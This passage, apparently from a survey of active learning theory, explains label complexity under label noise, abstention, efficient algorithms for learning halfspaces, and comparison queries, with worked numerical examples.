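With α = 1/2, the limit on the share of near-ties is proportional to t. With α = 0.9, it is proportional to t⁹, so near-ties are extremely rare. The condition approaches Massart noise as α approaches 1 and stops restricting the noise as α approaches 0.

### Binary search with unreliable answers

Suppose the person who judges heights gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, independently at each request. Ordinary binary search then fails, because one wrong answer permanently sends it into the wrong half. The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With 25 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time, so the search takes 300 requests instead of 12, and all 12 majorities are right with 95% probability. *S2* (2015) proves a general version of this method, which converts any algorithm for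 perfect labels into one for noisy labels. That version would use about 90 repetitions per question here, to guard against a wrong majority on any of the 3,689 people.

Probabilistic bisection, which Castro and Nowak describe in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, uses fewer labels. The learner assigns a probability to every place where the labels could change, then requests the label at the median, which has half of the probability on either side. For η = 0.25, it multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by 1.5 and those on the other side by 0.5. If the middle person is "tall", the lower half now holds 75% of the probability, and the learner next requests the label of someone a third of the way up. The learner never rules a place out, so later answers can correct an early mistake.

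An answer with flip rate η carries 1 − H(η) bits of information, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η). At η = 0.25 this is 0.19 bits, so by the counting argument behind the one-bit limit, the search needs about 5.3 times as many answers. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, credit Burnashev and Zigangirov with a 1974 method that comes close to this. For N possible places, it uses on average at most

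(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − η)/η)) / (1 − H(η))

labels. The table applies the formula to the 3,690 places in the height example, with δ = 0.05:

| Flip rate η | Bits per answer | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary binary search) | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 4 | 94 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 25 | 577 |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 100 | 2,278 |

The number of labels needed grows roughly like 1/(1 − 2η)², but this factor multiplies log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on ε. For η = 0.25, making the target error a thousand times smaller takes only 53 more labels.

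For other classes, Massart noise preserves the contrast between finite and infinite star numbers. Hanneke and Yang prove that, up to logarithmic factors, an active learner needs at most

min{s, (1 − 2η)d/ε} / (1 − 2η)²

labels. If s is infinite, this comes to d/((1 − 2η)ε), the same as for a passive learner, so intervals and halfspaces remain hard in the worst case. Noise also costs an active learner relatively more. At η = 0.45, the passive requirement is about ten times what it would be with perfect labels, while the number of labels for a binary search rises by a factor of more than a hundred.

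The savings also depend heavily on whether the class contains the best possible rule. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, study the case where every label still has a flip rate of at most η but the class may not contain that rule. Exponential savings for every distribution then require the class to have a finite diameter as well as a finite star number. Thresholds on a line have an infinite diameter, so exponential savings are no longer guaranteed even for them.

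### When asking again brings the same answer

Noisy binary search assumes that it gets a fresh, independent answer each time it queries the same example. This assumption is reasonable if the noise comes from a measuring instrument. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) notes that in other applications the noise is persistent, so the same question always gets the same answer. According to *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021), repetition sometimes increases the error.

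Hanneke and Yang's learner can obtain only one label for each example, so it asks about similar examples. It divides the examples into cells within which the best rule nearly always gives the same label, then takes the majority label among different examples from the same cell. In the height problem, it would ask about 25 people of almost the same height instead of one person 25 times. This takes more unlabelled examples. A pool of 3,689 people has, on average, fewer than four in a height range that holds 0.1% of the population. An average of 25 in that range would take a pool of 25,000.

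The mistakes on neighbouring examples must still be independent. If a radiologist always mistakes a certain kind of tumour for scar tissue, all the labels in that cell are wrong in the same way, so the majority label is wrong too. In effect, the labels follow the radiologist's rule. If that rule is in the class, the learner will reproduce the mistake, and if it isn't, the problem is misspecified. A second radiologist helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

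### Labels that approach a coin flip

In many searches, the answers become less reliable as the learner gets closer to its target. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Near that dose, the outcome for any one animal provides almost no information about whether the dose is too high or too low.

In 2008, Castro and Nowak worked out how this affects the search for a threshold. They assumed that |q(x) − 1/2| grows like the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1, where κ = 1/α. When κ = 2, q(x) crosses 1/2 in a straight line. They expect this case to be the most common in practice, because errors in measuring the examples smooth out any sudden jump. In this case, after n labels, the active learner's excess error is of order 1/n and the passive learner's is of order n^(−2/3). With 1,000 labels, these are 0.001 and 0.01,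 ignoring constants.

The exponents follow from a short calculation that works for any α. Under Tsybakov noise, a rule with excess error ε can disagree with the best rule on up to about ε^α of all examples. If it disagrees on that many, the correct label in the region of disagreement is on average only ε/ε^α = ε^(1−α) more probable than the wrong one. Detecting a difference this small takes about 1/ε^(2−2α) labels from that region. A passive learner draws an example from the region only once in every 1/ε^α draws, so it needs about 1/ε^(2−α) labels in total.

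For α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the rules disagree on 10% of examples, and a label there matches the better rule 55% of the time. The active learner needs on the order of 100d labels, and the passive learner needs on the order of 1,000d. In an August 2026 theorem, Hanneke and colleagues proved that passive learning requires (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) labels, up to a constant factor, for fixed noise parameters. The general upper bounds for active learning still contain logarithmic factors.

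Castro and Nowak's method needs to know κ in advance. In 2011, Hanneke showed that A² achieves similar improvements without this knowledge, for any class with a finite disagreement coefficient. Hanneke and Yang then proved that active learning beats passive learning under Tsybakov noise for every class of finite VC dimension, as long as α lies strictly between 0 and 1. The table gives the orders of magnitude for ε = 0.0001, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d and s:

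| α | Passive | Active, finite star number | Active, infinite star number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 25,000 | 6 | 10,000 |

The star number matters only when α is above 1/2. A class with an infinite star number always requires about 1/ε labels, here 10,000, to search for small exceptions. When α is 1/2 or less, resolving the noise already takes at least that many, so the search adds little. For classes with an infinite star number, the saving is greatest at α = 1/2 and disappears as the labels become cleaner, whereas it keeps growing for classes with a finite star number.

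The learner has to give up on some examples to achieve these bounds. If the more probable label in a cell has probability 50.5%, identifying it takes on the order of 10,000 labels, but choosing the wrong label on a tenth of all examples would add only 0.001 to the error. If the probability is 60%, about 25 labels are enough, and the same mistake would add 0.02. Hanneke and Yang's learner therefore limits how many labels it uses in each cell and drops the examples in cells that exceed the limit.

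This works because near-ties are rare under Tsybakov noise. A weaker assumption, the Bernstein condition, requires only that rules with excess error ε disagree with the best rule on at most about ε^α of examples. Suppose the line is divided into ten equal stretches, the label in each is a 55–45 coin flip, and for each stretch the class contains one rule that differs from a central rule only there. Any two of these rules disagree on at most 20% of examples, but the learner may have to check all ten stretches. At about 100 labels each, that takes 1,000 labels, as many as a passive learner needs. Under Tsybakov noise with α = 1/2, by contrast, only about a tenth of all examples can be this noisy. Hanneke and Yang prove that the two conditions can lead to very different label complexities in active learning, although they are practically equivalent in passive learning.

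The savings also extend to richer classes, whose boundary is a smooth curve or surface. With κ = 2 and a curve in the plane that has two bounded derivatives, Castro and Nowak's rates give about 320 active and 3,200 passive labels for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. More features or rougher boundaries increase both numbers, but their ratio remains ε^(−α), which is 10 here. *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) assumes instead that q(x) itself is smooth. Its learner doesn't need the degree of smoothness as an input. It starts by assuming very little smoothness, then assumes more in each round and keeps the labels it has already settled.

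As α approaches 0, the active and passive rates converge. Zhu writes that no active learner can outperform a passive one in this limit. This is true of how the number of labels grows with 1/ε, but the constant factor of about 1/ν from Hanneke's 2025 theorem remains.

### Declining to predict

Near-ties require many labels only because the learner has to predict one label or the other. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy let it abstain and count each abstention as 1/2 − γ of a mistake, where γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.01, an abstention counts as 0.49 of a mistake, barely less than the 0.5 that a random guess would average. With abstentions counted this way, the learner's error rate may be at most ε above that of the best rule in the class, which cannot abstain.

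Their simplest illustration has a single example, whose label is 1 with probability either 0.501 or 0.499. If ε = 0.001, a learner that has to predict must find out which probability is correct, because the wrong prediction adds 0.002 to its error. This takes about 680,000 labels for 95% confidence. Even the better prediction is wrong 49.9% of the time, so a learner that can decline to predict for a penalty of 0.49 does better by declining, and it needs no labels.

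With a larger class, the learner checks how much the surviving rules disagree. Suppose two of them have made almost the same number of mistakes but disagree on 20% of examples. Exactly one of them is right on each of those examples, so their average error there is one half. Declining on all of them saves 0.01 × 20% = 0.002 compared with that average. Once the labels show that neither rule beats the average by more than this, the learner can stop and decline wherever the two disagree. If instead every pair of surviving rules disagrees on few examples, the disputed region is small, provided that θ is not too large, and the learner continues much as CAL does. The right rule need not be in the class, so the method works under misspecification as well as noise.

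The resulting bound is of order θd/γ², multiplied by the square of a logarithm in 1/ε, so the savings are exponential when θ is bounded. For ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, leaving out θ, d and logarithms, an active learner that may decline needs about 10,000 labels. Without the option to decline, both active and passive learners may need on the order of 100 million. Declining also helps a passive learner, which then needs about 1/(γε), or one million. If ε is at least γ, the bound offers no improvement, because 1/γ² is then at least 1/ε².

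The result also depends on comparing the learner with a rule that can't abstain. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) shows that the advantage disappears if the learner must match the best rule that can abstain, because it would then have to determine whether an example's q(x) is just above or just below 1/2 + γ, which is as hard as resolving a near-tie at 1/2.

Zhu and Nowak's own method estimates q(x) directly, using a class of functions that predict probabilities. For each example, it computes the range of values that the surviving functions allow. With γ = 0.05, a range of 0.55 to 0.7 lies entirely above 1/2, so the learner predicts 1 without requesting a label. A range of 0.47 to 0.53 lies within γ of 1/2, so it declines to predict and requests no label. It requests a label only for a range such as 0.4 to 0.58, which contains 1/2 but extends more than γ from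 it. A learner that requests a label for every uncertain example could waste its label budget on examples where q(x) = 1/2 and either prediction is equally good.

With high probability, this learner declines only on examples whose q(x) is within γ of 1/2, so it never declines under Massart noise if γ is small enough. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner may decline on at most 0.8% of examples when η = 0.25 and ε = 0.001, but it tolerates any degree of misspecification. Zhu and Nowak's guarantee holds only if some function in the class is within ε of the true q(x) everywhere.

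Zhu and Nowak suggest leaving the declined cases to a human expert, as in medical imaging. But if a case is a near-tie because experts disagree about it, one more opinion of the same kind adds little information. With γ = 0.01, it would match the more common answer at most 51% of the time. The expert needs information the original labellers lacked, such as another test or the patient's history. Under misspecification, by contrast, the answer may be obvious to any expert, and the learner declines only because no rule in its class can express it.

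These cases also keep arriving after the training data has been labelled. If a fifth of all examples are near-ties, a system that processes a million cases may refer 200,000 of them to a person, however few labels it needed for training. If nobody is available to handle them, the learner can guess at random, which adds 0.002 to its overall error when γ = 0.01.

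## Can the savings be had in reasonable computing time?

Many of the bounds so far come from learners that no computer could run. Even for a simple class such as separators through the centre of a sphere, a learner that keeps a list of surviving rules would have to start with about (1/ε)^(d−1) distinguishable rules, or 10^27 when d = 10 and ε = 0.001. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Langford and Schapire, 2015) notes that most known methods for arbitrary classes and arbitrary label noise have to enumerate the rules this way.

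If the labels are perfect, a learner often doesn't need to list every candidate classifier. CAL, for instance, only has to check whether the linear separators that fit the labels so far disagree about an example. Each label is a linear constraint on the separator, so linear programming can do this check quickly.

When labels are noisy, there may be no separator that fits them all, and the learner has to find the one that makes the fewest mistakes. This is NP-hard (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013, *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*), so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Approximate answers can be just as hard to find. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are distributions for which the best separator makes almost no mistakes, yet no polynomial-time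 learner does noticeably better than guessing (Yan and Zhang, 2017, *Revisiting Perceptron*). This holds even with unlimited labels, whereas Price and Zhou's hardness result concerns the choice of queries. Fast methods therefore have to assume something about the examples, the noise or both, and most of them learn separators through the origin.

### Correcting a single separator

The perceptron, a method from the 1950s, stores only one vector v, perpendicular to its current boundary. If it mislabels an example x whose label is y (+1 or −1), it adds yx to v. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) prove in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning* that the perceptron needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to reach error ε, however cleverly it selects examples. If the examples have length one, so does every correction, while v grows no faster than the square root of the number of corrections.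 Until many corrections have made v long, a correction made when v is nearly right therefore overshoots. On a sphere, the perceptron can't hold its error at 0.001 until it has made about 4,000 corrections, or at 0.0001 until it has made about 400,000.

Their remedy is to subtract 2(v·x)x from v instead. This reflects v in the plane perpendicular to x, so an example that was 0.01 on the wrong side of the boundary is now 0.01 on the right side. Mistakes closer to the boundary get smaller corrections, and with perfect labels no correction increases the error. The learner requests labels only for examples within a threshold distance of its boundary, and halves the threshold when too few of those labels reveal a mistake. If the examples are spread evenly over a sphere and the labels are perfect, the learner needs about d log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller logarithmic factors, and never has to store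 an example.

### Narrowing the band

In *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, Balcan and Long (2012) prove a similar result for every distribution whose density has a concave logarithm. Besides the Gaussian, this includes the uniform distribution over any convex region. Their learner follows the margin-based approach of Balcan, Broder and Zhang:

1. Label a batch of random examples and find a separator that fits them.
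2. Draw new examples, but request labels only for those within a distance b of the current boundary.
3. Use linear programming to find a separator that fits all the labels so far.
4. Halve b and return to step 2, for about log₂(1/ε) rounds in total.

Suppose the examples are Gaussian with variance one in every direction, and the learner's current separator is tilted by 0.1 radians (about six degrees) from the true one. It mislabels 3.2% of examples. A band that extends 0.2 to either side of the separator contains only 16% of the examples but 98% of these mistakes, so the separator is wrong about 20% of the time inside the band. To halve the overall error, the next separator needs an error rate of roughly 10% there. In the next round, the tilt and the band are both half as large, and the learner again has to reduce the error rate inside the band from about 20% to roughly 10%.

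Learning to a fixed accuracy such as 10% takes on the order of d labels, so the total is about d log(1/ε), which matches the lower bound. Balcan and Long show that for any log-concave distribution with standardised coordinates, a band whose width is a constant multiple of the tilt contains all but a small fraction of the mistakes. The last band holds a fraction of order ε of all examples, so the learner must look through about 1/ε examples for each label there. It still inspects only about d/ε examples in total, as many as a passive learner would label.

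### Wrong labels in the band

A single wrong label can make the linear programme in step 3 unsolvable. Awasthi and colleagues therefore look for a separator w that minimises a substitute for the number of mistakes, the hinge loss. An example x with label y adds

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ)

to the total. An example on the correct side adds nothing if it is at least τ from the boundary. Closer examples and those on the wrong side add an amount that grows in proportion to distance. The total is a convex function of w, so standard methods find its minimum quickly.

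However, the hinge loss gives distant mistakes much more weight than near ones. With τ = 0.1, an example 0.01 on the wrong side adds 1.1 to the loss, while one that is 2 on the wrong side adds 21. A few wrong labels far from the boundary could outweigh many correct ones. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by using only examples from the band and considering only separators close to the current one. They also reduce τ along with b, so that typical losses stay comparable from round to round. The band therefore saves labels and keeps the hinge loss close enough to the number of mistakes to be useful.

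Their guarantee allows the wrong labels to be anywhere, provided that the best separator's error ν is at most a constant C times ε. The limit arises because all the wrong labels may fall inside the band, where their share grows as the band narrows. If ν is 0.001, they could make up 0.6% of the labels in a band that holds 16% of the examples, but 10% in a band that holds 1%. If C were 0.1, the guarantee would take the learner only as far as a separator that differs from the best one on 1% of examples. The learner uses on the order of d² labels, times a power of log(1/ε). According to Yan and Zhang, a later analysis reduced this to about d log(1/ε) for the evenly covered sphere.

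### Massart noise at any rate

Under Massart noise, each label is wrong with probability at most η, so wrong labels can't be concentrated in the band. This should make learning easier, but the first guarantee for hinge loss on the sphere covered only values of η below about two in a million. A version that used polynomial regression handled any η below one half, but the number of labels it needed grew like d to a power proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)⁴. If the constant of proportionality is 1, then for η = 0.25 and d = 100 this gives 100^16, or 10^32.

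Yan and Zhang went back to the reflection update and showed that it can tolerate any flip rate below one half on an evenly covered sphere. Their learner requests labels only at distances between b/2 and b on the positive side of its current boundary, because a reflection would hardly change v if the example were much closer. If the band is narrow enough, the true boundary puts nearly half of its examples on the negative side. Out of 100 requests with η = 0.25, about 50 examples are then truly negative. The expert labels 37 or 38 of them negative, and each of these answers turns v towards the truth. The expert also mislabels 12 or 13 of the other 50 as negative, and these turn it away by similar amounts. The net gain is about half of what perfect labels would bring, or a fraction 1 − 2η in general. The label complexity is about

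d log(1/ε)/(1 − 2η)²,

close to the lower bound that they prove. Running time grows like d²/((1 − 2η)³ε), up to logarithmic factors.

This argument depends on the symmetry of the sphere. For log-concave distributions, *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (Zhang, Shen and Awasthi, 2020) changes the update so that the effects of wrong labels cancel. If the expert contradicts the current prediction, the learner takes a step of size 1 − η towards the expert's label. If the expert agrees, the learner takes a smaller step, of size η, towards the prediction.

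With η = 0.25, the steps are 0.75 and 0.25. If the expert errs a quarter of the time and the prediction is right, the average movement is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0. If the prediction is wrong, the expert contradicts it three quarters of the time, and the average movement is 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the right direction. Because the step sizes depend on η, the method needs a known upper limit on the flip rate. It also requires more labels than Yan and Zhang's method when the noise is severe, because the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² becomes 1/(1 − 2η)⁴, which at η = 0.45 is an increase from 100 to 10,000.

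The same method can use fewer labels when the true separator is sparse. If the separator uses only s of the d features, the label complexity is proportional to s and depends on d only through logarithms. This saves many labels when, for example, only 20 of 10,000 features matter. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces* (2018) had obtained a similar bound for flip rates below a small constant.

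The table shows the progress for separators through the origin, leaving out constants, δ and smaller factors:

| Method | Examples | Noise tolerated | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with reflections (2009) | evenly covered sphere | none | d log(1/ε) |
| Linear programming in a band (2012) | log-concave | none | d log(1/ε) |
| Hinge loss in a band (2013) | log-concave | any pattern of errors, if ν is at most Cε | d² times a power of log(1/ε) |
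| Reflections in a band (2017) | evenly covered sphere | Massart, any η below 1/2 | d log(1/ε)/(1 − 2η)² |
| Updates that cancel noise (2020) | log-concave | Massart, any η below 1/2 | d log(1/ε)/(1 − 2η)⁴ |

### What fails without assumptions about the examples

If the examples may come from any distribution, efficient algorithms face a limit on accuracy that does not depend on the number of labels. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, by Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), summarises the known results: efficient algorithms can reach an error of η + ε under Massart noise, and hardness results indicate that none can do better in general.

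The best separator may have a much smaller error than η, because η is only an upper limit on the flip rate. Suppose the expert errs 25% of the time on 4% of examples and never on the rest. The best separator has an error of 1%, but η is 25%, so the efficient guarantee is no better than 25%. A learner with unlimited computing time could get arbitrarily close to 1%. The two guarantees are the same only when the expert errs at the same rate on every example.

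These results are about passive learning, but the limit also applies to active learners. A passive learner could run any efficient active method by revealing each label only when the method requests it. An efficient active learner that beat η would therefore yield an efficient passive learner that also beat η.

### Separators with an offset

Separators that need not pass through the origin are harder to learn, both in the labels needed and in computing time. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* shows that when one side of the separator is small, an active learner needs many labels, however long it computes, unless its pool is enormous. Two papers from 2026 study the computing time, but both concern passive learning with Gaussian examples, so neither shows how to save labels by choosing which examples to label.

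*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that polynomial time is enough for separators through the origin, while the best known running time for an arbitrary offset is d to a power of order log(1/ε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, taking the power to be the natural logarithm, this is about 10^14 steps. A matching lower bound applies to algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, which include most known methods. The difficulty arises when the separator leaves very few of the examples on one side. If the smaller side holds at least a fixed fraction of them, the running time is again polynomial in d and 1/ε.

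Their own contribution is a test of the assumptions. Given labelled data, the algorithm either rejects the data or returns a separator with a certificate that its error is close to the best possible. It rarely rejects data that are Gaussian with Massart noise. The certificate remains valid even if the data violate these assumptions, so a user doesn't have to assume they hold. The running time is similar, with a power of log(1/ε) in the exponent.

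Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, study separators with only about a fraction ε of the examples on the smaller side. Their method averages only the examples with the rarer label. If the smaller side holds 0.1% of the examples and the labels are perfect, this average lies about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre, in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows how the boundary is oriented.

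Whether this works with noisy labels depends on where the mistakes occur. If the expert errs on 10% of all examples, however clear they are, a sample of a million contains about 900 correctly labelled rare examples and 99,900 common ones mislabelled as rare. The signal in the average becomes more than a hundred times weaker. If mistakes become less frequent away from the boundary, however, the common examples mislabelled as rare come mostly from near it, so they also pull the average in the right direction. The method then needs about d/ε + 1/ε² labels, compared with d/ε² for the best known efficient method under uniform noise. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is two million labels compared with a billion, ignoring constants.

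The two kinds of noise correspond to different kinds of annotator. Careful annotators make mistakes mostly on ambiguous cases, while those who sometimes answer without looking make them on any case. Mazumdar and colleagues show that a batch of labels from careful annotators can provide the initial direction, and that labels with uniform noise are then enough to refine it at the lower cost.

### Using a training routine as a black box

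The methods above depend on the geometry of separators. For other classes, an active learner can use an existing training routine as a black box, or "oracle", to search for a good rule. An error-minimisation oracle takes weighted, labelled examples and returns the rule with the smallest weighted error. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's algorithm can use such an oracle to find the two rules it compares for each example without listing the others.

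Early methods of this kind requested nearly every disputed label. Langford and Schapire's algorithm, Active Cover, uses importance weighting, but keeps the query probabilities small while ensuring that the weighted labels still give reliable comparisons between the current best rule and its competitors. The learned rule is as accurate as a passive learner's would typically be with all n labels, up to constants and logarithms, and the leading term in the number of requests is at most

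4θνn.

With θ = 2 and ν = 0.01, this is 80,000 labels for a stream of a million examples. If θν is above one quarter, the bound does not guarantee any saving. It also grows in proportion to n, as expected from the agnostic lower bound.

This guarantee assumes an oracle that can solve the same NP-hard problem as before, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes. In practice, users rely on ordinary training routines that may miss the best rule. Active learning with such routines usually beat passive learning in Langford and Schapire's simulations, but the size of the gain depended on careful tuning.

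A regression oracle is easier to supply. It returns the function whose numerical predictions have the smallest squared error, which for linear functions is ordinary least squares. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) uses one in COAL, an algorithm for problems with K possible labels in which some mistakes are worse than others. For each example, COAL computes the range of costs that well-fitting functions predict for each label. It queries the cost of a label only if that label could still be the best choice and its range is wide.

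To find the upper end of a range, COAL adds the new example to the data with the highest possible cost and refits the function. It adjusts the weights to find how high the prediction can go while the function still fits the earlier answers well. In theory, this takes on the order of Kn⁵ calls to the oracle for n examples, where K is the number of labels. With two labels and 1,000 examples, that is about 2 × 10^15 calls, which is polynomial but far too many to run in practice, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a faster approximation in their experiments. On a collection of Reuters news articles, it achieved a lower cost than passive learning with one sixteenth of the queries.

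Under a condition similar to Massart noise, the number of queries COAL makes grows only with log n if the disagreement coefficients are bounded. Without any condition on the noise, COAL saves little in the worst case. Both guarantees assume that the class contains the function that gives the true expected costs. This is a stronger assumption than containing the best possible classification rule, which only has to identify the label with the lowest expected cost.

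### Regression with the wrong model

When this assumption fails, regression can produce a bad rule even though the class contains a perfect one. Suppose 30% of examples lie at −1 on a line and have label 0, 60% lie at 1 and have label 1, and 10% lie at 20 and have label 1. The learner fits a straight line to the labels and predicts 1 wherever the line is above one half. The line 0.5 + 0.02x classifies every example correctly. But least squares gives approximately 0.64 + 0.03x, because the distant group flattens the line. This line is above one half at all three points, so the fitted rule mislabels the 30% of examples at −1, and more labels would not fix this.

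*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) replaces the assumption with a weaker condition. Roughly, wherever the true probabilities favour a label, the best-fitting function in the class must favour it too, by at least a margin that depends on how strong the true preference is. A function that predicts 0.6 where the true probability is 0.9 may therefore be acceptable. The three-group example violates the condition because the fitted line favours label 1 at −1, where the label is always 0.

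Misspecification creates a further problem for active learners because they fit their functions only to the examples that are still uncertain. If the class contains the true function, that function is the best fit in every region. Otherwise, the best fit can change as the uncertain region shrinks. In the example, removing the distant group would change the least-squares line to 0.5 + 0.5x, which makes no mistakes on the rest. The 2025 algorithm therefore combines several classifiers, using each only in the region where it is confident, instead of trying to narrow the class down to a single function. The final rule may thus lie outside the original class. Under the weaker condition, the algorithm matches the accuracy and label complexity of earlier regression-based methods. The condition depends on the true probabilities, so users can't verify it just by checking how well a function fits their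 labels.

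## Can richer questions than asking for a label save more?

A line can divide 1,000 points on a circle in about a million ways, so 20 ideal yes-or-no questions could identify the correct division. A learner that can only ask for labels may still need all 1,000. Much of this gap comes from the restriction to labels, and an expert can often answer questions whose answers give more information about the labeling rule than a single label does.

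### Comparing two examples

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that can ask which of two examples is more positive, as well as asking for labels. For instance, it can ask which of two films somebody liked more, as well as whether they liked a particular film. Developers use the same kind of comparison to train reward models. A halfspace labels an example x positive if a linear function f(x) is positive, and a comparison shows which of two examples has the larger value of f. If both examples have the same label, the comparison also shows which is closer to the boundary.

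In the plane, their learner repeats four steps:

1. Request the labels of 30 random examples whose labels are still unknown.
2. Use comparisons to find q, the positive example closest to the boundary, and v, the closest negative one.
3. Draw two rays from q that just enclose the other positive examples in the batch, and infer that everything between the rays is positive.
4. Do the same from v for the negative examples.

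The inference in step 3 is always correct. Let p and r be positive examples in the batch, one on each ray. Any point x between the rays equals q + a(p − q) + b(r − q) for some a and b that are not negative, and f is linear, so

f(x) = f(q) + a(f(p) − f(q)) + b(f(r) − f(q)).

Since q is the closest positive example to the boundary, neither bracket is negative. Therefore f(x) is at least f(q), and x is positive.

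Suppose the points lie evenly around a circle and at most one is negative. The rays from q then leave out only the two arcs between q and its nearest neighbours in the batch, which on average hold about a tenth of the points. Each round takes at most 60 questions, so about 300 questions reduce a million unlabelled points to about ten.

### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues extend this argument to other classes and other kinds of question. They define the inference dimension as the smallest k such that, for any k examples and any true rule, at least one example's label can be inferred from the answers to all permitted questions about the others. If the learner may ask only for labels, the inference dimension is one more than the star number, so it is three for thresholds and infinite for halfspaces in the plane. Allowing comparisons reduces it to five for halfspaces in the plane.

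A finite k is enough because most labels in a large enough random sample can be inferred from answers about the other examples. In a sample of 4k + 1 examples, any group of at least k includes one whose label follows from the answers about the rest of the group. Removing such examples one at a time until fewer than k remain removes more than 3k, or over three quarters of the sample. The label of each removed example follows from the answers about the other 4k. Since the examples are in random order, a learner that asks every allowed question about the first 4k can infer the label of the last with probability at least 3/4.

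It follows that a batch has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining pool. The learner needs two batches per halving on average, and about log₂ n halvings for a pool of n. Sorting a batch takes on the order of k log k comparisons, so the total is of order

k log k · log n.

Conversely, if the inference dimension is larger than k, there are k examples and a rule such that any one label could change without affecting any answer about the others. Each comparison involves two examples, so a learner that asks fewer than k/2 questions asks nothing about at least one example and can't know its label. As with labels alone, the worst case is therefore either logarithmic in 1/ε or of order 1/ε.

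### Why comparisons can fail in three dimensions

For planes through the origin in three dimensions, the inference dimension is infinite. Kane and colleagues' proof uses points such as

xⱼ = 10ʲ · (1, j, j²), for j = 1, …, n.

For every i, there is a plane through the origin whose linear function takes the value 10ʲ(1 − 2(j − i)²) at xⱼ, which is positive at xᵢ and negative at every other point. Because of the factor 10ʲ, each point is also farther from the plane than the one before, whatever i is. The learner therefore finds out nothing about i by comparing the other points with each other, and has to check the points one by one.

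With 1,000 points, this construction needs coordinates more than 1,000 digits long. Kane and colleagues show that when the coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to N, the inference dimension in d dimensions is at most of order d log(Nd). In three dimensions with N = 1,000, it is at most 102. Among 102 examples, at least 51 have the same label. Sorting 51 of these by distance from the boundary gives 50 steps from one example to the next. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to choose which steps to add up but fewer possible sums, so two different choices must give the same sum. Rearranging that equation expresses one example in terms of the others, much as x was expressed in terms of q, p and r.

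A margin also reduces the number of questions needed. If the closest example is at least η times as far from the boundary as the farthest, about d log(1/η) log n questions are enough, up to smaller factors. Even when η is one billionth, log(1/η) is only about 30. Kane and colleagues show that the dependence on the dimension d is unavoidable by constructing n examples in n + 1 dimensions that have a large margin and still require on the order of n questions.

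Another option is to restrict the distribution. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, prove that about d log(1/ε) questions are enough for halfspaces under any log-concave distribution, even if the boundary does not pass through the centre. The learner needs both comparisons and a choice of examples. If the examples fill a ball evenly, comparisons among random examples still leave a requirement of order 1/ε. Choosing examples but asking only for labels takes at least on the order of

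(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1))

labels, because about that many separate caps of volume ε fit around the surface of the ball, and any one of them might be the only positive region. In ten dimensions, each extra decimal place of accuracy then multiplies the requirement by at least 6.6, compared with 10 for passive learning.

Comparisons save even more when the learner must never mislabel an example but can leave a fraction ε of them unlabelled. If the examples are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, labels alone then require on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) queries. In five dimensions, making ε ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many queries. With comparisons, about d log²(1/ε) queries are enough. This result holds for any distribution that doesn't put too many examples very far out or very close to a single hyperplane.

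### Made-up examples

For separators through the origin, comparing x with x′ is the same as asking for the label of x − x′, because f(x) − f(x′) = f(x − x′). That point may not be in the pool. A learner that can query any point can turn the search for a halfspace into a series of binary searches.

In the circle example, the learner can ask for the labels of the four corners of a surrounding square twice as wide as the circle. If all four labels are the same, the whole square lies on one side of the line, and so does every example. Otherwise, the line crosses the two sides whose corners have different labels. A binary search along each of these sides finds the crossing points, which determine the line. With evenly spread examples and ε = 0.001, 20 halvings on each side are enough, so the learner asks 44 questions in total, while one limited to points on the circle may need about 1,000.

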